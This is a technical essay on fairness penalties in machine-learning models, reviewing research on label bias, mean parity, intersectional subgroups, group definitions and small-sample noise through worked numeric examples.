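Suppose two equally large groups of employees have average performance ratings of 45 and 55, and an ordinary model's scores have the same averages. A group-aware penalty moves both averages towards 50. Now suppose supervisors rate everyone in the first group 10 points too low, so that the true average is 55 in both groups. The table shows how much squared error the wrong averages add, first in this case and then in a case where supervisors take off only 5 points, so that half of the gap is real:

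| Groups' average scores | Judged by the records | Judged by the truth, gap all bias | Judged by the truth, gap half real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 (no penalty) | 0 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 47.5 and 52.5 (gap halved) | 6.25 | 31.25 | 6.25 |
| 50 and 50 (parity) | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

When the gap is all bias, parity halves the added error measured against the truth, but a developer who checks the model against the ratings sees the error rise by 25. When half of the gap is real, parity is exactly as far from the truth as using no penalty, and the most accurate model halves the gap.

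In general, the added error is the squared error in the overall average, plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the model's gap and the true gap. A penalty of this kind changes only the second part. Full parity therefore brings scores closer to the truth whenever more than half of the recorded gap is bias, whatever the groups' sizes. Because of the first part, parity still leaves an error of 25 in the third column, where the scores average 50 and the true average is 55. To fix that, the developer would have to know that supervisors underrated the first group rather than overrated the second.

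### Simulations with known bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the argument on data where they knew the true outcomes. They generated some datasets with true outcomes unrelated to group membership. For others, they treated the recorded outcomes in the COMPAS reoffending data as true and added label bias. They trained classifiers on the biased labels, some with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, and measured accuracy against both the biased and the true labels.

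The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when judged by the biased labels, but they were more accurate when judged by the true labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. On COMPAS, this result depends on a test set that Wick and colleagues had resampled to give both groups the same reoffending rate. Without the resampling, fairness lowered accuracy when there was little label bias and raised it when there was a lot, which is the kind of crossover expected from the arithmetic above.

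Wick and colleagues concede that the result can look circular, since they assume the truth is fair and then find fairness helps. They reply that a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies parity, so imposing parity doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. That is correct, but the result still depends mostly on the assumption of equal true outcomes, as the COMPAS data without resampling show.

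A second experiment, more useful to developers, used training data that contained too few members of the protected group with positive outcomes. A penalty computed on those data overcompensated, and the classifier selected the protected group at a higher rate than the other group in a representative test set. Wick and colleagues then computed the same penalty on a large representative sample of people whose outcomes they didn't use, and the selection rates stayed almost equal. An employer could likewise compute the penalty on all past applicants, not just those it hired.

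A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published *Unlocking Fairness* in 2019, called the method's assumption that the extra data are fair a critical limitation, and objected that all the experiments used synthetic data. (The COMPAS data combine real features with synthetic label bias.) According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, the paper was accepted for its ideas despite weak experiments.

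The larger difficulty is that developers seldom know how much bias real records contain. The COMPAS data come from one Florida county with its own pattern of policing, and include only the crimes that came to light within two years. Those are good reasons to suspect bias, but a developer can't tell from them whether it accounts for 10% or 90% of the gap between groups. Wick and colleagues leave that judgement to the practitioner.

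### Noisier information about one group

Even when the records are correct, a group can be at a disadvantage if the features predict its outcomes less well. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) set label bias aside and study this case in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* Their fairness condition is equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of qualified people in each group.

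In their example, qualified people average 4 on an exam in both groups. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other, and every distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. These cut-offs wrongly reject 2.3% of the qualified people in the privileged group and 6.7% in the other. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 makes these rates equal, but it also accepts 16% of that group's unqualified members, so the group's overall error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%.

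Dutta and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, there is always an ideal dataset on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the ideal dataset for this example, the second group's unqualified members average 0 instead of 1. A cut-off of 2 is then the best choice for both groups, with an error rate of 2.3%.

This theorem is weaker than it sounds. A cut-off of 3 would also be the most accurate one on an imaginary dataset where unqualified people average 2, but that is no reason to use it. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal data are not unique, and suggest choosing the version closest to the real data. Deciding whether the exam really was a worse measure for one group requires evidence about the exam, which the theorem does not provide.

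### Modelling a world without the bias

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) try to construct the missing unbiased data. They imagine a world in which group membership has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. The developer first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. For every variable that group membership affects, an algorithm then gives each member of the disadvantaged group the value found at the same rank in the other group. For example, a Black applicant at the 70th percentile of debt among Black applicants gets the debt of a white applicant at the 70th percentile among white applicants. The algorithm also adjusts the outcomes.

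To test two such algorithms, Leininger and colleagues trained models on unadjusted data, penalizing the absolute gap between the groups' average predicted probabilities at 11 different strengths. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In simulated credit data, a stronger penalty lowered the AUC on ordinary test data but raised it on test data from the bias-free world. It also raised the AUC on the adjusted test data, so the adjustment seems to have recovered the bias-free world reasonably well.

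They then repeated the test on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The penalty again lowered the AUC on the original data and raised it on the adjusted data, though the changes were small because only 5% of applicants were Black. A model trained and tested on adjusted data had an approval gap of about 1 percentage point, compared with 19 points for a model trained and tested on the original data. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.72, but they come from different test data, so they are not evidence that fairness left accuracy unchanged.

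The reversal on adjusted data is also nearly automatic. The adjustment removes the difference between the groups' outcomes, so a model with a smaller gap will tend to fit the adjusted outcomes better. The reversal confirms that the algorithm worked, but not that the lenders were biased. The recorded outcome is whether a lender approved the loan, and the data don't include repayment. If some Black applicants had debts that made repayment less likely, the adjusted data would hide a real risk. Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that they treated every link between race and approval as unjust, and that the method depends on a correct causal graph.

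### Differences that a relevant factor explains

Many people would accept some of a gap and object to the rest. Suppose a model predicts the pay, in thousands of euros, of equally many men and women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | 60 (75% of men) | 56 (25% of women) |
| Junior staff | 40 (25% of men) | 36 (75% of women) |
| Average | 55 | 41 |

Seniority explains 10 points of the 14-point gap, and the other 4 points separate men and women of the same seniority. A group-aware model reaches mean parity by adding 7 to every woman's score and subtracting 7 from every man's. A senior woman's prediction is then 63 and a senior man's 53, so women are now predicted to score 10 points higher than men of the same seniority. This adds 49 to the mean squared error, whereas removing only the 4 points that seniority doesn't explain adds 4.

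When several factors are relevant, few people share exactly the same values, so direct comparisons become impractical. Calders and colleagues therefore use their propensity model to reduce the factors to a single probability of belonging to a group. In the example, the probability of being a woman is 25% for senior staff and 75% for junior staff. The researchers divide people into five strata by this probability and require the groups' average predictions to be equal within each stratum.

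*Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators* (Ogura and Takeda, 2020) shows where this can fail. If there are too few strata, people in the same stratum still differ in the relevant factors, and the constraint also removes part of the explained gap. Adding strata is not always possible. If one group is small, or the factors almost determine group membership, some strata will contain members of only one group. And if the model has few features, one constraint per stratum can leave no solution except a constant prediction.

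The paper's own models, called FairCEEs, replace the strata with a single constraint. One version weights each person by 1 divided by the probability of belonging to their own group, given the relevant factors. Senior women and junior men get a weight of 4, and junior women and senior men get 1.33. In the weighted data, half of each group is senior, so the average is 50 for men and 46 for women. This 4-point gap is the unexplained difference, and the constraint requires the corresponding gap in the model's predictions to be zero. A second version, called doubly robust, also predicts outcomes from the relevant factors. Its estimate of the unexplained difference is right if either the weights or those predictions are right.

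Ogura and Takeda tested how well each method estimates the unexplained gap in simulated data, where they knew the true gap. With groups in an 80:20 split, the squared error was 48.6 for the raw gap, 10.3 for strata, 6.8 for weighting and 6.5 for the doubly robust version. When a person's group could be predicted almost perfectly from the factors, the error was 21.4 for weighting, 14.9 for strata and only 1.6 for the doubly robust version. Weighting probably did worse than strata because a few people got very large weights.

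They also give a proof that the weighted constraint never gives a larger training error than full mean parity, provided the weighted gap lies between zero and the raw gap. But the proof assumes the model can match any set of outcomes, which a linear regression with a few features cannot do. The conclusion is plausible for most data, since closing a smaller gap usually adds less error, but it isn't guaranteed. On the Adult data, FairCEEs had both a lower loss and a smaller gap than strata. On COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, it is hard to name a winner because nobody knows how much of the gap is explained.

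All these methods need someone to decide which factors count as legitimate. If the employer in the example promotes women too slowly, seniority is partly a result of discrimination, and adjusting for seniority hides that discrimination. For COMPAS, Ogura and Takeda chose features that were strongly correlated with both race and reoffending. A record of past arrests could pass that test even if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, so correlation is a poor guide to which factors are legitimate.

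### When equal predictions would do harm

Sometimes groups' outcomes really do differ, and the model has to reflect that. In several American health insurance markets, regulators adjust payments to insurers using a formula that predicts how much each enrollee's care will cost. If the formula predicts too little for a group of patients, insurers lose money on them. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, cite evidence that insurers respond by covering drugs, services and doctors in ways that deter those patients.

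Zink and Rose predicted 2016 spending for a sample of 100,000 privately insured people, using age, sex and 62 health conditions. About 14% had a mental health or substance use disorder. Their spending averaged $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Mean parity would set both groups' average predictions at about $6,650, so an insurer would lose an average of almost $4,900 a year on each person with such a disorder.

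The ordinary regression was already $1,872 too low for this group. It doesn't include membership of the group as a feature, and the formula's own list of conditions covers only some of the relevant diagnoses. Adding group membership would bring the group's average residual to zero in the training data. But the information may be unavailable, and paying insurers more for a diagnosis can encourage too much or too little treatment. Zink and Rose therefore left membership out and compared five ways of reducing the group's average residual during training:

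- **Average constraint:** the group's average prediction must equal its average spending.
- **Weighted average constraint:** the group's average prediction must lie a chosen fraction of the way from the ordinary model's to the group's actual spending.
- **Covariance constraint:** the covariance between group membership and the residual must stay below a limit.
- **Residual gap penalty:** λ multiplies the squared difference between the two groups' average residuals, a penalty Calders and colleagues had proposed.
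- **Net compensation penalty:** λ multiplies the average underpayment for the group, with its sign.

The table shows the fairest version of each that they tried. R² is the share of the variance in spending that the model explains:

| Method | Underpaid per person with a disorder | Overpaid per other person | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | $1,872 | $293 | 12.9% |
| Residual gap penalty | $1,208 | $188 | 12.8% |
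| Weighted average constraint | $411 | $62 | 12.6% |
| Net compensation penalty | $232 | $34 | 12.5% |
| Average or covariance constraint | $46 | $4 | 12.4% |

The two best methods removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² from 12.9% to 12.4%, a relative drop of 4%. Mean squared error rose by only about 0.6%, because most of the variation in medical spending is unpredictable.

The residual gap penalty looks weak partly because Zink and Rose summed the squared errors over tens of thousands of people instead of averaging them. Their λ of 30,000 is equivalent to less than 0.4 for an averaged loss. The net compensation penalty, by contrast, is signed, so it can overshoot. At a λ of 30,000, the model's payments for people with disorders were far too high, and R² fell to 9%.

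These models do not use group membership to set payments, so they raise the group's average payment by increasing the amounts added for conditions its members tend to have. The amount added for schizophrenia, for example, rose by 180%. The group's average payment can therefore be right while insurers still lose money on members whose diagnoses are not in the formula.

The two best methods also did badly in simulations where the regression had the wrong form. In one, with samples of 1,000 people, R² fell from 56% to −33%, which is worse than predicting the average for everybody. The protected group in that simulation was about 6% of the population and the features identified it poorly, so the model probably had to change many other people's predictions to correct the group's average. A 98% improvement for a 4% loss is a best case, and the tradeoff may be much worse on another dataset.

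A penalty on residuals also relies entirely on the recorded outcomes being right. In the example of the biased ratings, scores averaging 45 and 55 have an average residual of zero in both groups, so a residual penalty would not correct the supervisors' bias. Zink and Rose note the same danger in their field, where current spending may reflect some patients' poor coverage. Mean parity doesn't rely on the records, but it assumes that the groups should have equal averages. Which assumption is safer depends on the outcome. A hospital bill is harder to distort than a supervisor's opinion, although it measures the care a patient received, not the care they needed.

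### Finding kidney failure equally often

Rose later worked with Nakamoto and colleagues on a classifier for kidney patients, where the main concern is missed cases. About 4% of the white patients in their data progressed to kidney failure, compared with 7% of the Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients. Equal average predictions would understate the risk for the higher-risk groups. Nakamoto and colleagues instead penalise gaps between groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of patients with kidney failure whom the model flags in advance. In training, they approximate this rate by the average predicted probability among patients who progressed to kidney failure.

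The study covers 67,901 American primary care patients aged 35 or over with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The model used age, sex, diagnoses and test results from 2017 and 2018 to predict who would have kidney failure in 2019. Of these patients, 2,817 did. The model didn't use race or ethnicity. It flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, because missing a case does more harm than treating someone more intensively than necessary.

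Without a penalty, the model found 38% of cases. Its true positive rate averaged 7 percentage points lower for Asian, Black and Hispanic non-white patients than for white patients. The best penalised model cut the average gap to 1 point and found 39% of cases, with the same overall accuracy. The gaps for Black and Hispanic non-white patients disappeared, but the gap for Asian patients fell only from 15 points to 10.

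Asian patients made up 2% of the sample, and only about 100 of them developed kidney failure, so even the size of their gap is uncertain. Other penalty weights reduced the gap to between 2 and 4 points, but those models found only 27% to 32% of all cases, a serious drawback in a study meant to find more of them.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because kidney failure is rare. One constrained model that Nakamoto and colleagues used for comparison had 96% accuracy, against 95% for the best penalised model, but it found only 14% of kidney failure cases.

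The paper's baseline figures also conflict. Black and white patients have the same true positive rate of 38% in one set, but there is a 6-point gap between them in another, so the size of the improvement for Black patients is less certain than the 85% suggests. The trade-off was less favourable in the paper's simulations. Giving fairness and accuracy equal weight reduced average unfairness by 8 points and accuracy by 3 when all groups were of moderate size, and reduced both by 7 points when all groups were small.

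The accuracy of a true positive rate depends on how accurately the data record who became ill. Nakamoto and colleagues counted patients as having kidney failure if they had the diagnosis or if a formula put their kidney function below a threshold. Older versions of that formula adjusted the result by race, so the same blood test result could count as kidney failure for patients of one race but not another. The study used the 2021 version, which does not adjust for race.

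### Collecting better data instead

A penalty redistributes errors between groups, while better data may reduce them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

- **Variance** comes from having too few training examples, and falls as the developer adds more.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, comes from a model too simple to fit the group, and a more flexible model reduces it.
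- **Noise** is what nobody could predict from the available features, and only new features reduce it.

If two groups differ in noise, no model can give them equal error rates and still predict as accurately as the features allow. If they differ in variance, a penalty may reduce accuracy where collecting more data would not have. In the Adult data, a classifier missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this difference by 40%.

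Chen and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited data, a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain. They suggest finding the people among whom the gap is largest and collecting new features for them. Among managers and executives, the classifier missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, compared with 54% and 46% in other occupations. "Manager" may cover too wide a range of jobs, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

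To show how a new feature changes the trade-off, Dutta and colleagues add a second, independent measurement to their exam example. On this measurement, the disadvantaged group's qualified members average 2 and its unqualified members 1, again with a standard deviation of 1. The group's lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. Rejecting only 2.3% of its qualified members, as in the privileged group, now gives an error rate of 7.3% instead of 9.1%. They prove that a new feature helps in this way only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. They also consider whether it is unfair to ask disadvantaged applicants for more information, and answer that an employer can collect it from everybody.

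More data of the same kind does much less to reduce the gap between groups' average scores, because the model still learns whatever gap the records contain. Chen and colleagues do not analyze biased labels, and their remedies all treat the recorded outcome as correct.

A developer who suspects biased labels needs a better measure of the outcome, though a small sample of it may be enough. An employer who doubts its supervisors' ratings could have outside assessors mark the work of 200 people from each group without knowing who did it. If marks have a standard deviation of 20 points, this would estimate the true gap between the groups' averages to within about 4 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a gap of 10 points from no gap, but not a gap of 5 from a gap of 7. The marks help only if the work itself doesn't reflect unequal training or assignments.

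## How the choice of groups changes the result

A disparity penalty closes gaps between groups but not within them, so the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose the developer in the running example compares the disadvantaged group with everyone else. The general and advantaged groups then form one group with an average score of 53.75, and the between-group variance falls from 64 to 30.25. A group-aware model reaches mean parity by adding 11 points to every disadvantaged person's score and subtracting 2.75 from everyone else's.

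The table shows what happens to the three original groups under each possible merger:

| Groups that the penalty compares | Added squared error | Disadvantaged | General | Advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three separately | 64 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Disadvantaged against the rest | 30.25 | 51 | 47.25 | 62.25 |
| Advantaged against the rest | 49 | 43.5 | 53.5 | 51 |
| General against the rest | 1.5 | 38.5 | 51 | 63.5 |

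Comparing the disadvantaged group with everyone else more than halves the loss of accuracy, but it leaves a 15-point gap between the general and advantaged groups, which are merged for the comparison. The general group's average prediction falls even though it started below the overall mean, and it ends up below the average for the disadvantaged group, which the penalty was meant to help. If a lender approves everyone above 60 and each group has a standard deviation of 15, the general group's approval rate falls from 25% to 20%, while the advantaged group's falls proportionally less, from 63% to 56%.

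In the last row, the merged group contains both extremes and averages 52.5, close to the general group's 50. Parity adds almost no error, and the disadvantaged group loses 1.5 points. The developer could truthfully report equal averages for the two groups while the original 25-point gap remained.

### Why splitting groups never makes parity cheaper

In a group-aware model with squared error, full mean parity adds the between-group variance of the ordinary model's scores. Suppose a developer splits some of the groups into subgroups. Write f for a person's ordinary score, S for their original group and T for their subgroup. By the law of total variance,

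Var(E[f∣T]) = Var(E[f∣S]) + E[Var(E[f∣T]∣S)]

The proof follows from what each term measures:

1. The left side is the variance of the subgroups' average scores, which is the price of parity after the split.
2. The first term on the right is the price before the split, because each group's average is the weighted average of its subgroups' averages.
3. The last term is the variance of the subgroups' averages inside each original group, averaged over the population. It cannot be negative, so the price cannot fall.

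Splitting the general group into halves that average 44 and 56 adds 0.6 × 36 = 21.6 to the loss in accuracy, raising it from 64 to 85.6. Splitting it into halves with the same average adds nothing.

In the extreme case, each person is a separate group. Mean parity then requires the same prediction for everyone, which raises the mean squared error by the total variance of the ordinary scores. In the running example, that increase is 289 if the scores within each original group have a standard deviation of 15.

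A weaker version of the result holds for any loss and for group-blind models. If all subgroups have the same average prediction, so do the groups they make up. Requiring parity between subgroups therefore leaves fewer models to choose from, and the best of them cannot have a lower loss than the best model with parity between the larger groups. This assumes that the model has the same information in both cases. If the subgroup labels also help it predict outcomes, splitting the groups may reduce the total error even though parity adds more error than before.

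### Small groups, weights and reference groups

Closing a gap of a given size adds less error across the population when one group is small. The disadvantaged group trails everyone else by 13.75 points, and closing that gap adds 30.25 to the mean squared error when the group is 20% of the population. If the group were 5%, with the same averages, parity would add only 9, because fewer people would have large changes in their scores. But each member's score would have to move 13 points instead of 11, raising the added squared error within the group from 121 to 171.

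Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, found the same pattern in classification. They kept the number of positive decisions fixed, as when a university has a set number of places, and used group-specific cut-offs to equalise selection rates. They measured how much this reduced precision, the share of selected people whose outcome was positive. On the Adult data, the loss consistently shrank when they randomly removed part of the disadvantaged group. With a fixed number of places, every place that one group gains comes from the other, so the number of places that move between groups cannot exceed the size of the smaller group.

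Averaged over selection rates from 1% to 100%, parity lowered precision by 2.5 percentage points on Adult, 2.6 on COMPAS and 0.5 on Law School. Goethals and colleagues suggest the Law School figure is low because its disadvantaged group is small. The Adult experiment is better evidence that group size matters, since it changed only the size of the disadvantaged group, while the three datasets differ in many ways. In other experiments on Adult, adding noise to everyone's features reduced the loss of precision from parity, but adding it only to the disadvantaged group's features increased the loss.

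Small groups contribute little to a share-weighted variance, so a limit on that variance can still leave them far from the average. With a limit of 10, a group that makes up 1% of the population can trail everyone else by 30 points. Wei and colleagues instead use a sum of absolute deviations that counts every group equally, so this group alone would add almost 30 points to the sum.

The choice of weights also changes who moves. Some developers compare every group with a single reference group, and then the choice of reference matters too. The table gives the groups' averages in the running example under five penalties on a group-aware model:

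| Penalty | Disadvantaged | General | Advantaged | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-weighted variance, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 58.0 | 16 |
| Unweighted variance, λ = 1 | 47.1 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 25 |
| Squared gaps from the disadvantaged group, λ = 0.2 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 56.9 | 29 |
| Squared gaps from the general group, λ = 0.2 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 16 |
| Squared gaps from the advantaged group, λ = 0.2 | 47.2 | 51.1 | 54.4 | 33 |

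The reference group is part of every comparison, so a small group moves further when it is the reference. The disadvantaged group gains 8.9 points when it is the reference and 5.3 when the general group is. The advantaged group loses 10.6 points when it is the reference and 7.2 when the general group is. The general group hardly moves in any row, because it is large and already close to the overall mean. At this λ, the disadvantaged group gains least when the largest group is the reference, even though that choice may seem neutral.

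A developer can also keep the reference group's scores fixed and change everyone else's. Full parity then adds 65 to the squared error if the general group is the reference, but 260 if the advantaged group is.

### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. If the four groups are equally common, the classifier accepts half of Black people, half of white people, half of men and half of women. It therefore satisfies statistical parity for race and for sex, but not for their combinations.

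Average scores can be equal across races and across sexes but still differ between subgroups that combine the two. Suppose four subgroups are of equal size, with Black men and white women averaging 60 and white men and Black women averaging 40. Both races and both sexes then average 50, so a penalty on the race gap and the sex gap is zero, but the variance between the subgroups is 100. By the law of total variance, full parity between the subgroups would add 100 to the mean squared error, while parity for race and sex separately would add nothing.

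Yang and colleagues use "independent fairness" to mean parity for each attribute separately, and "intersectional fairness" to mean parity for every combination of attributes. The number of combinations is the product of the number of categories in each attribute, so it grows quickly as attributes are added. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) note in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that a survey might offer 6 options for religion, 7 for race and 20 for country of origin. That makes 840 groups, so a dataset of 50,000 people would average about 60 people per group.

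A developer can't require parity for every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Similarly, people who score above 60 always have a higher average score than people who score below 60. The researchers therefore consider only subgroups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes. Even then, they prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, though standard learning algorithms often work in practice.

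The training method alternates between searching for the subgroup with the largest violation and retraining the classifier with a penalty on the violations found so far. On the Communities and Crime data, the method approximately equalised false positive rates across all groups that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes could define, and the classifier kept some predictive power.

The method multiplies each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with the limit. A limit of 0.5 percentage points allows a difference of 1 point for a subgroup that makes up half the population, but 50 points for one that makes up 1%. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, object that this weighting gives less importance to underrepresented groups, which should arguably be the focus of intersectional fairness. But without the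 weights, the search could keep finding tiny subgroups whose rates differ only by chance.

Yang and colleagues show how to combine the subgroups' cut-offs when the lender doesn't know which subgroup an applicant belongs to. For selection-rate parity, the best cut-off is an average of the subgroups' cut-offs, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each. Suppose the cut-offs are 60% for white men, 52% for white women, 50% for Black men and 38% for Black women. If the lender estimates from an applicant's features that these probabilities are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the applicant's cut-off is 54.4%. The lender has to estimate the probabilities well for every subgroup.

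### Repairing one attribute and worsening another

Closing the gap for one attribute can widen the gap for another. Suppose men average 10 points more than women, and a group-aware model closes the gap by adding 5 points to women's scores and subtracting 5 from men's. If women are 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the average rises by 1 point for white applicants and falls by 1 for Black applicants. A race gap in favour of white applicants therefore grows by 2 points. If women were a larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants, the same adjustment would narrow that gap.

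Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 fairness methods on five datasets, with four kinds of model and three fairness measures. Improving fairness for one protected attribute reduced it for another in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. An average of 57.5% isn't far from what chance alone could produce, but the reduction was both large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases.

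The harm was less common when disadvantages tended to occur together. On COMPAS, where the two protected attributes had a slight positive correlation, the methods made predictions less fair on the other attribute in 33% to 41% of cases. On Default, where sex and age had a slight negative correlation, they did so in 76% to 84% of cases. These correlations are close to zero, so the overlap between disadvantaged groups probably explains only part of the difference.

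Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, which applies to a method that reverses decisions near the cut-off. White women and non-white men each have one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute, so many of them score close to the cut-off. If the method favours women, it accepts more white women and rejects more non-white men, which widens the race gap.

Repairing both attributes at once lowered accuracy by 2.4% on average, compared with 2.1% for repairing one. The average loss of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.8% to 1.7%. Losses grew more sharply for Prejudice Remover, which adds a penalty during training. Its loss of accuracy rose from 0.4% to 1.6% and its loss of F1 from 3.4% to 10.4%. It also reduced the widest selection-rate gap between subgroups by 42%, more than any other method. Reweighting the training data lowered accuracy by 0.2% whether one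 attribute or both were repaired, and reduced the widest gap by 20%.

### Coarse race categories

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), Simson, Fabris and Kern examined 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that researchers commonly drop small minorities or combine them into an "other" group. They often do this to reduce the number of groups to two, because many methods can't handle more.

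*Inside the Black Box* (2023), a study of models that predict college students' success, tested merging racial and ethnic groups. It compared a privileged group of white and Asian students with an unprivileged group of Black, Hispanic and multiracial students. It also compared each racial or ethnic group with all other students, because closing the overall gap may leave large differences among the unprivileged groups. In the Californian income data, merging all non-white adults would hide the widest gap, which is between Black and Asian adults.

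Training on the finest groups does not always give the smallest gap between them. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network and five fairness algorithms on Californian census data, treating Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. Whichever grouping they used for training, they measured the widest gap in true positive rates between the finest groups. For travel times to work, the smallest gap was 3 percentage points, from an algorithm based on the work of Kearns and colleagues and trained on two groups. Perhaps the finest groups were too small for the algorithms to learn reliable patterns.

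Wang and colleagues also tested ways to handle people whose recorded race is "other". Treating them as a separate group often worked best for predicting employment, but for predicting income, some algorithms did better when the researchers reassigned each of these people to the racial group of the most similar individual. They conclude that developers should choose training groups using both experiments and knowledge of the setting, but should generally evaluate the model on the finest groups available.

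### Age cut-offs

Age has no natural groups, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) argues that dividing such an attribute into bins discards the differences within each bin and the order of the values. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) cites a survey that lists treating age as a category among the main sources of age bias in AI.

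Suppose applicants' ages are evenly spread from 20 to 60, and average scores fall steadily from 60 for the youngest to 40 for the oldest. With a cut-off at 40, the age from which American employment law protects workers from age discrimination, the younger group averages 55 and the older group 45. A group-aware model closes the gap by lowering the younger group's scores by 5 points and raising the older group's by 5. Before the adjustment, the average 39-year-old scores 1 point more than the average 41-year-old. Afterwards, the 41-year-old scores 9 points more. The gap between 20-year-olds and 39-year-olds is unchanged.

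Parity adds 25 to the squared error in this case. A cut-off at 30 gives the same 10-point gap, but parity adds only 19 because the younger group is smaller. With four equal age bands and a cut-off at every tenth birthday, parity adds 31. A developer can instead treat age as a number and remove its straight-line relation with the scores, which adds 33 and leaves no jump at any birthday. However, this method would miss a disadvantage that affected both the youngest and the oldest applicants.

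*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) keeps groups but lets an algorithm set their boundaries. The algorithm looks for groups whose members face similar levels of discrimination, and the paper's main example is skin tone in photographs of faces. For a fixed number of groups, minimizing the variance of average scores within groups also maximizes the variance between them. These boundaries help find disparities, but achieving parity between the resulting groups also requires a large loss of accuracy.

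### Noise in small groups

Small groups can appear unequal by chance. Suppose several groups have the same true average score and a standard deviation of 20, and the developer has data on 25 people from each. The groups' observed averages will have a variance of about 400 / 25 = 16, although their true averages are identical. With ten such groups, the gap between the highest and lowest observed averages would be about 12 points on average.

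If a developer shifts each group's scores to equalise these observed averages, then with ten groups the shifts add about 14 to the expected squared error and create real gaps in the population where none existed. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, warn that such exaggerated disparities may lead developers to give up more accuracy than necessary.

They prove that, on average,

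observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

The observed variance here is unweighted and divides by K − 1, where K is the number of groups. The correction subtracts the groups' average sampling variance and replaces any negative result with zero. With 25 people per group, an observed variance of 30 becomes 14, and an observed variance of 12 becomes 0. The subtraction alone gives an estimate that is right on average, but replacing negative results with zero makes it slightly too high on average when the true variance is near zero. A corrected value of 14 from an observed 30 suggests that only about 47% of each group's observed deviation is real, so a developer could remove that fraction instead of all of it.

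Measuring the uncertainty of the estimate requires a further correction. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data and recalculates the estimate. The original sample contains noise and each new sample adds more, so Lum and colleagues subtract both amounts, which total about 31 in the example with 25 people. They tested this on simulated groups of 50 people each with equal true performance. Intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time did so 99.7% of the time with both corrections, and never with only one or neither.

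On the Adult data, uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals for these differences included zero. This does not prove that the rates are equal, because small samples may also be compatible with a substantial gap.

The correction can also fail for the smallest groups. It estimates a rate's sampling variance as rate × (1 − rate) / n, where n is the number of people in the group. In a group of one, the observed rate is either 0 or 1, so the estimated variance is zero even though the actual variance is greatest at that size. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain only one person.

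Noise also matters during training, because algorithms usually compute the penalty on small random batches of data. A subgroup of 1 in 500 people would be missing from about 60% of random batches of 256. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and combinations of attributes, and requires batches with enough people from every subgroup. In one of its image datasets, one subgroup is hundreds of times larger than another.

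With small batches, a penalty on averages can also push people in the same group towards more similar scores, because its expected value includes the sampling variance, which falls as those scores get closer together. With five people from each group in a batch and λ at 1, the expected total loss is lowest when everyone's score moves about a sixth of the way towards their group's average. This loses accuracy without bringing the groups' averages any closer. Larger batches reduce the problem, as does sampling more people from small groups.

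### Wrong group labels

Even rare recording errors can hide much of a small group's disadvantage. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and averages 40, while the majority averages 60. If a random 5% of each group is recorded as belonging to the other, about a third of the people recorded as minority members actually belong to the majority. The recorded averages are then 46.4 and 59.9, which shrinks the apparent gap from 20 points to 13.5. A group-aware model that closes the recorded gap leaves a real gap of about 8 points, but checks that rely on the records show equal average predictions.

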